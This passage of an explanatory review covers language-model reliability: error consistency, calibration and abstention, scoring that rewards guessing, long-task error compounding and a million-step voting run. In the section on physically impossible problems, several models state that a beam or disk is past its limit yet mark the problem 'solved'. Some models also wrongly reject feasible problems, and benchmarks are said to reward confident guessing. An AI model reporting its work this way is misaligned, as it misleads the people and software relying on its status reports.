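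Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that error-incoherence groups together failures with different causes and remedies. That seems right, since the measure depends only on the final outcomes of the attempts.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Althoubi found that reasoning makes errors more alike, and Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. The studies measure different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Althoubi's collision index compares only the wrong answers with one another, while Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. For example, if a model is right half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its collision index is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

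The definitions imply an exact relation for a single question. Let p be the chance of a right answer and C the chance that two wrong answers match. The squared bias is (1 − p)² for the correct option plus (1 − p)²C for the wrong ones, and the total error is 2(1 − p). Therefore

error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + C)/2.

More similar wrong answers lower the result, and higher accuracy raises it. Reasoning does both, so error-incoherence can go either way. On GPQA-Diamond, turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 57.4% to 69.5%, and its collision index from 0.609 to 0.744. For a single question with those values, error-incoherence would rise from 0.66 to 0.73, even though the wrong answers became more alike. (The model's actual figure depends on how its errors are spread across questions.)

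The studies also differ in what they varied, as Althoubi turned reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning. Althoubi cites Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced a reasoning model to keep reasoning past its normal stopping point. Its answers became more varied and less accurate. Reasoning may therefore make a model's answers more consistent at its normal length but more varied again if the model has to continue.

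Neither measure alone shows whether voting will help. When p = 0.4 and the wrong answers are all identical, 40% of the error is variance, yet voting lowers accuracy. If the wrong answers are all different, voting over enough attempts almost always finds the right answer at the same p.

### What causes the errors?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the suspected cause, keep everything else fixed and check whether the errors change.

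Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Statistical theory predicts this for any independent answers, so the experiment doesn't show what share of errors sampling noise causes. In Althoubi's voting results on MATH-500, about three quarters of the errors remained after a vote over eight answers, so sampling noise can't be the main cause there.

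Turning off sampling can lock the model into a bad path, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 on the four-block puzzle, so it isn't an alternative to voting.

Another proposed cause is an early wrong step that later steps build on. Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) tested this on chains of thought that had led to a right answer. They put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, which has no reasoning training, then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), 22.3% on general knowledge (MMLU) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

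The type of alteration mattered much less than the task. Changes to numbers or arithmetic operations led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on the hard set's multi-step arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on grade-school problems. On the grade-school problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer as if the altered step weren't there. Some wrong answers on the hard tasks may have had other causes, because Gemma got only 58% of those tasks right to begin with. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted text than those that ignored the error.

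Planted errors did less damage in the reasoning-trained model that Jia and Mu tested, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found similar resilience in nine open reasoning models. They altered each model's own chain of thought at five points, with seven kinds of change, including a faulty step and an invented mathematical fact. In most settings, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

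Recovery seems to depend partly on expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain of thought, the content stayed the same but many of these expressions disappeared, and accuracy fell. After some changes, recovery also made the chain of thought more than three times as long.

These experiments show that a wrong step can cause a wrong answer, but not how often this happens when researchers don't intervene. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, on which recovery should be easiest. Another model wrote the planted errors, and a model may detect another model's mistake more readily than its own. Artificial edits may also affect a model differently from steps it writes itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that, in decision-making tasks, such edits to a chain of thought had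 small and unstable effects compared with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations and the researcher selects one with the desired property.

An early wrong step can produce either kind of error. If the step was random, other attempts will probably avoid it, and voting will help. If the model misreads the question the same way each time, every attempt will start from the same mistake.

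Shortcuts learned in training would explain many systematic errors. A shortcut is a rule that usually worked on the training examples but isn't valid in general. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded exactly 737 buses up to 738, and most school bus problems do require rounding up. The river-crossing failures might have a similar origin, if models had seen few of the larger puzzles. These cases fit the explanation, but none of the studies described here tested it directly. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model on data that differed only in how often the shortcut worked, and then comparing their errors.

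Althoubi cites some evidence, from Saha and colleagues (2026), that reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers narrows the range of paths a model explores. They examined only chains of thought that had led to right answers, so the result doesn't show that training creates shared wrong answers. A difference in training also can't explain Althoubi's own comparison, because the two modes used the same weights and differed in whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

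The last proposed cause is the fixed depth of the network. A language model passes each token through a set number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can do before producing the next token. Writing out steps eases the limit, because every new token gets another pass through the layers. This explanation fits the object-tracking experiment, in which nearly every model did better with reasoning on. But written steps also give a model a record to look back at, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between limited depth and limited memory as causes of the errors.

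A direct test of whether limited depth causes errors would change only the number of layers. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem, but they increased depth and width together. Limited depth is a plausible reason for failures with reasoning off, such as GPT-5.2's wrong answer about five binary digits. It is a weaker explanation when a model has thousands of tokens to work with, and it doesn't explain why models make isolated mistakes when counting well below their limits.

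## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A majority vote can't remove an error that a model makes on every attempt, but such errors would do little harm if the model declined to answer the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would misread 20 of 1,000 invoices, with no visible pattern. If it passes 50 invoices to a clerk and all 20 are among them, nobody needs to check the other 950. This works only if some signal, such as the model's stated confidence, separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

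### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. To measure calibration, testers usually group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

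A calibrated model's confidence can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If a model is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Abstention requires ranking, meaning that the model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that reports 99% on all its right answers and 97% on all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but withholding every answer below 98% would remove all its errors.

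Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A tester with enough marked answers can replace each stated confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that confidence level. This normally leaves the answers ranked by confidence in the same order, so it can't fix poor ranking.

The user then picks a threshold, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is lower. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, a calibrated model might face 1,000 questions and be 99% confident on 600 of them, 90% on 300 and 50% on 100.

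| Threshold | Coverage | Expected wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86 | 8.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

A higher threshold reduces errors but causes more abstentions. No threshold gives this model a zone of reliability at a tolerance of one error in 1,000, because its most confident group contains six wrong answers that nothing distinguishes from the 594 right ones. Even if a model did meet that tolerance, showing this with the 3/n bound would take about 3,000 error-free answers, or 5,000 questions at 60% coverage.

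The trade-off also means that accuracy on answered questions can make a model look better than it is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that this measure ignores the drawbacks of leaving questions unanswered, and recommends comparing methods when they answer the same share of questions. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, gave five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions three times each, with and without the option "I don't know". With the option, all five were more accurate on the questions they answered but got fewer right overall. GPT-6 Astra was especially likely to answer only a few. Answering so few may be sensible if an error does far more harm than referring the question to a person, but accuracy alone can't show whether it is.

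### The safe operating area

Moros-Daval's safe operating area would give users either a correct answer or "I don't know". To build it, she proposes first estimating the model's confidence, either from its outputs alone or from its internal states and token probabilities, and then setting a rejection rule. For example, the model might reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 80%.

Moros-Daval also wants to judge such rules by where the remaining errors fall. For a LLaMA model doing additions, she plots the shares of correct, wrong and avoidant answers against how hard the sums are for people, and redraws the plot at each confidence threshold. Average accuracy doesn't show this pattern, which matters because a wrong answer to 3913 + 92 is more dangerous than one to a 50-digit sum. A user would probably check the long sum but not the short one. She says earlier work on rejection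 looked only at the average.

Her paper is a two-page outline of work in progress, with no results for reasoning models. A threshold alone can't achieve what she describes, because even with perfect calibration, an 80% threshold lets through some answers that have a one in five chance of being wrong.

### Why guessing pays

The way developers score models also discourages abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess for the same reason students do in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average however small p is. In a sample of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use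 such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in the later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

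Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for two levels of confidence.

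| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.8 | Expected score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −199 | −49 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right confidence threshold varies. A wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit is more harmful than one about an acronym. If the prompt includes the penalty, one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

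The argument shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from scoring. It also shows that wrong answers aren't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of stored answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it answers very few questions.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

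Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), giving each the 4,326 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer lost 3 and 9 points respectively, all four had negative scores, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

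In one simple check, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so it would have lowered the models' scores on an ordinary leaderboard. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. Like voting, though, it can't catch an error that a model makes every time.

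Small models told to abstain when their confidence is below a threshold respond far more to the wording of the instruction than to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5, although they should have abstained at least as often if their estimates of being right stayed the same.

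Moon then showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only problem. These are small models, and the four frontier models' decisions did move in the right direction, but a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model abstains based on its chance of error.

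One way around this is to let ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct, and used marked answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into a calibrated confidence. The software kept only the answers whose confidence was above the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.9, coverage fell, as it should, from 46% to 17% and 4%, while average accuracy on the kept answers rose from 71% to 82% and 89%.

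However, these figures come from models calibrated on the same kinds of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the models on one set of trivia questions and applied the 0.75 threshold to another, they scored worse than if they had always abstained. A threshold that works in testing may fail when the mix of questions changes. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee, also depends on the calibration questions being similar to the test questions.

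### Questions that nobody could answer

Sometimes a question can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack key details, while others rest on a false premise, call for a personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The mathematics and science questions are standard problems with everything before the final question removed.

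Researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies, counting a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. No model did well across all the datasets, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, often by inventing the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

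The chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem has no solution, but often answer it anyway. Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict this pattern, because training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for ending with "there isn't enough information". Tülu 3, another model family, abstained less after this kind of training.

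Two small open models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning models in general. Kirichenko and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of o1, and the judge disagreed with human annotators on 12% of a sample. A prompt that described when to abstain improved the results and added few needless abstentions, so part of the problem is default behavior that an instruction can change.

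Unanswerable questions also test whether a model can detect missing information, but a zone of reliability depends most on whether it can detect its own likely errors on questions that do have answers. A model could flag every problem that leaves out a needed weight and still give 10,314 as the product of 127 × 82 with high confidence, when the correct answer is 10,414.

### Does reasoning improve confidence or inflate it?

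The evidence on calibration is mixed, and weaker than the evidence on abstention. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) claim in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that beyond some point, longer reasoning makes a model more confident but not more accurate. They suggest that the model commits to an answer in the first few steps and that later steps mostly add support for it. They used 47 trick questions and reported results at several reasoning lengths for only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B.

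The numbers don't support the claim. Hiremath and Hiremath report that expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, but also that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same answers.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. The models' accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

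*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of measuring confidence in models that answer questions about images, including the probability a model gives its answer and how often repeated attempts agree. With reasoning on, the probability became a worse guide to whether the answer was correct in most of the tests. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems, the probability's calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement between attempts became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison.

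A plausible reason for the difference is that once a chain of thought has ended in "so the answer is 12", the model will almost certainly give 12 as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability of that answer token then mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion. Repeated attempts start again from the question, so variation between them also reflects uncertainty in the reasoning.

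*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether it can solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates whether its particular answer is right. Training a model on both improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Whether reasoning improves calibration therefore depends on which confidence is meant. For current frontier models, none of these studies shows how many errors remain among the most confident answers, which is what someone running a model unsupervised needs to know.

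### Physically impossible problems

A model may also work out that something is wrong and carry on anyway. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested this with two kinds of engineering problem (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*). Each problem involved either a steel beam, which collapses above a certain load, or a spinning turbine disk, which bursts above a certain speed. Two independent solvers calculated each limit. Yang and Wang then set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it, so that about half the problems were impossible.

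Each model had to return several engineering quantities and mark the problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang didn't warn in the prompt that some problems were impossible. In separate questions, they asked for the limits alone, to check whether the models could calculate them. The table gives results for eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible problems wrongly rejected (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
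|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Eleven of the 12 models calculated at least nine of the ten limits precisely enough. Those 11 still failed to reject 127 of 418 impossible problems, or 30%. At least 21 of these failures were calls that returned no answer, including 15 of Gemini 4 Argon's beams, and a missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong one. The failures were also very uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems they received, including some only 0.01% over the limit, with no false alarms. (Seventy successes rule out only failure rates above about 4%.)

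Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together rejected three of 60 impossible beam problems. They accepted some beams with loads 10% or 30% past the point of collapse, although their typical errors in calculating that limit were at most 0.014%. In 27 of the 74 impossible problems that the three models answered and accepted, the reply included a statement that the load or speed was too high, or a limit lower than the load or speed in the problem, but still gave the status as "solved". All 27 replies came from the two Claude models. Software that reads only the status would pass these results on.

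Some of these errors may come from how the problems were worded. The beam text didn't say which of two beam sections sets the strength at the middle support, and 14 of the 20 beams are possible if it is the stronger one. But the other six are impossible either way, and the three models rejected them in only two of 18 replies. After Yang and Wang spelled out the assumption, Claude Opus 5 rejected five of the 20 beams. In 13 of the other 15 replies, it said the beam was impossible but still accepted it.

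Models might also choose "solved" because they can give only one status label per problem, and three of the four quantities requested for a beam stay valid after collapse. If so, rejections should fall as a problem asks for more valid quantities. But on a new set of beams, Claude Opus 5's rejections rose from 14 of 20 when the problem asked for no valid quantities to 18 of 20 when it asked for three.

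Claude Opus 5 recognized impossible problems much more reliably when asked only about feasibility than when asked for a full answer. Yang and Wang wrote 80 new problems and asked, in a separate call, only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beam cases, and neither model rejected a feasible one. When Claude Opus 5 had to give full answers to the same 40 impossible problems, it accepted 21. It could judge feasibility but often didn't act on that judgment during a larger task.

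A version of Kalai and colleagues' rule also helped some models. It gave one point for a correct answer, zero for "cannot solve" and minus nine for a wrong answer. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting five of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, without rejecting any possible ones, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 possible beams. Giving Claude Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. It accepted 28 impossible problems with the tool, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

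Yang and Wang suggest asking the feasibility question before accepting a full answer, though they haven't tested a system built this way. The check would take one extra call per problem. Someone also has to think of the limit beforehand, so the check offers little protection against an impossibility the system's designer didn't foresee.

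## Do small error rates add up over many steps?

Asking a model whether a beam can hold its load takes one call, but many jobs take hundreds, each building on the results of the last. In those jobs, an error rate that looks harmless on a single step can make most attempts fail.

### The compounding argument

The earlier calculation for the Tower of Hanoi applies to any job in which errors are independent and a single error ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete them 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/100) per step, or about 99.9%.

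| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | Effectively zero | 1 step |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 1,053 steps |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, the best-known proponent of this argument, applied it to single tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Training can lower e, but LeCun argued that it can't remove the problem, and he called such models "doomed" on a slide in a 2023 talk. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if e is 1%, half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens.

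The same formula also implies that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which is n = ln s / ln p, where p is the per-step accuracy. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this number. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same probability of success.

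### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. If a model always gets 98 steps of a job right and gets the other two right half the time, its average success rate is 99%, but it completes the job only 25% of the time, not the 37% the formula gives. For a given average, uneven success rates across steps always lower the chance of completing the job.

Uneven risk can also make a long answer safer than its length suggests. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and Dong (2025) say that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. If nearly all the risk lies in a few decisions, the exponent should be the number of those decisions, not the number of tokens. They also say that errors on the important tokens vary between attempts, so voting can remove them. This claim about voting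 is too optimistic for the reasoning models Althoubi tested, whose wrong answers often matched.

The assumption that errors are independent is just as doubtful. Suppose a model misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and gets 10% of that run's steps wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet 90% of its 100-step runs are perfect. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

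The weakest assumption is that models never recover. A LessWrong post, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, points out that writing out the reasoning can raise the chance of a correct final answer, which couldn't happen if every extra token only added risk. Claude Opus 5's correct answers to the hardest *HyperLogic* problems, typically about 73,000 tokens long, are good evidence for this. If one token in 10,000 had been a fatal error, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of that length would have been correct. Fatal errors must be much rarer than that, and a likely reason is that the model can correct its mistakes.

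However, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents rarely recovered from an early error when they chose one step at a time, but often did when they compared possible future paths before acting.

### How repairs change the result

Suppose a checker catches and repairs a share d of all errors before the next step begins. If the error rate is e, the chance of completing n steps becomes

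[1 − e(1 − d)]ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Adding a checker that repairs nine in ten errors helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. But d has to be the share of errors that the checker catches in this job. A second copy of the same model may miss exactly the errors that the first copy consistently makes.

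Some errors can also wait. A programmer can fix a bug an hour after writing it, for example. Miranda describes this case as a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance of being on track after many steps settles at

r / (e + r).

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this is about 91% whether the job takes 100 steps or 100,000, so it no longer falls to zero as the job gets longer. However, the model must be able to undo its mistakes, which is possible for a draft but not for a payment it has already sent. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits language models paired with software that checks their work, but gives no results.

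### A long task with the plan supplied

A model can fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks the necessary knowledge, or makes a mistake in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the third kind of failure, so they gave each model the knowledge in a dictionary and the plan as a sequence of words. The dictionary assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

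The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. If it had stayed constant, an error rate of about 4.5% per turn would have given the same result.

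To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a long history does some harm by itself. This effect shrank in larger models and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less vulnerable to this second effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

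Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, because one mistake increases the chance of the next. It can't cause the first mistake, so it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used reasoning. They were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the history. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect, but deleting old turns from the history reduced it. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

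In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words. The table shows four reasoning models from 2025. Its last two columns follow from the pⁿ formula.

| Model | Words added at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word | Implied length at 99% accuracy |
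|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 98 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 19 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 17 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 words |

GPT-5's result is impressive, but a user who needs 99% reliability might have to stop at 98 words instead of 2,176. The figures in the last column may be too low, because a reasoning model can correct itself and so may make very few errors on short lists. Only tests on short lists could show whether it does.

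### Do newer experiments find the same decline?

Later work has mostly found that accuracy falls as procedures get longer, but not at a constant rate. *LongProc* (2025) compared models' results on long written procedures with the pⁿ formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results fitted the formula on two tasks, but the error rate per entry usually rose with length. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), accuracy on arithmetic procedures was about 43% lower on average with 95 steps than with five, and models rarely corrected themselves within an answer.

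The kind of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models that had to process an item and update a written counter at each step. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed the counter far more than the item processing. A model can therefore handle each item correctly and still lose track of where it is in the task.

The most recent models also decline on less regular work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that builds 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code program fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level when the chain reached 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such research, concludes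 that no theory yet predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

### A million moves without an error

If a model's error rate is too high, software can combine several of its answers at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and gave it no tools.

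The model made one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone. The model replied with its move and the resulting position. The prompt included no history before the previous move, so a long record of past answers couldn't mislead the model.

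Software then discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens, broke the required format, or gave a position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It counted identical replies as votes for the same answer and kept requesting replies until one answer led every other by three votes. It put the winning position into the next call. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues put the model's error rate on replies of normal length at around one in 1,000 per move. They had calculated from a trial on a sample of moves that the run needed a lead of at least three for a 95% chance of finishing. By their formula, three is the minimum lead for error rates between about one in 4,500 and one in 270. The run needed more than three million calls. A stronger reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even at one call per move, because each call costs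 so much more.

### Why a lead of three was enough

Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a wrong result by (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. With an error rate of 0.2%, that factor is about 1/500.

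| Required lead | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Raising the lead from three to four would allow a task about 500 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead, k, therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of calls depends mainly on the number of steps, since each step needs at least k calls.

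Voting works only on small pieces of the task. At an error rate of 0.2% per move, a complete list of a million moves would practically never be right, so if the system voted on complete lists, there would be no correct list to vote for.

### What made the task suitable

The run is unusually strong evidence for a zone of reliability in the tolerant sense. Under the 3/n bound, 1,048,575 correct moves would rule out error rates above about one in 350,000. That bound applies to the whole voting system, not to gpt-4.1-mini alone. It also treats the moves as independent trials, although they all came from one run of one puzzle with one strategy. The evidence that the system can finish such a run is one success in one attempt.

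The task also suited the method very well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and a short program could have made every move. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the model's execution. Each move depended only on the previous move and the current position, and the software could reject some bad replies, such as those with a missing disk, without knowing the right answer.

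The errors were nearly random. In two trial passes over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.2%, each pass would contain about 20 errors, and most of them would appear in both passes if they were systematic.

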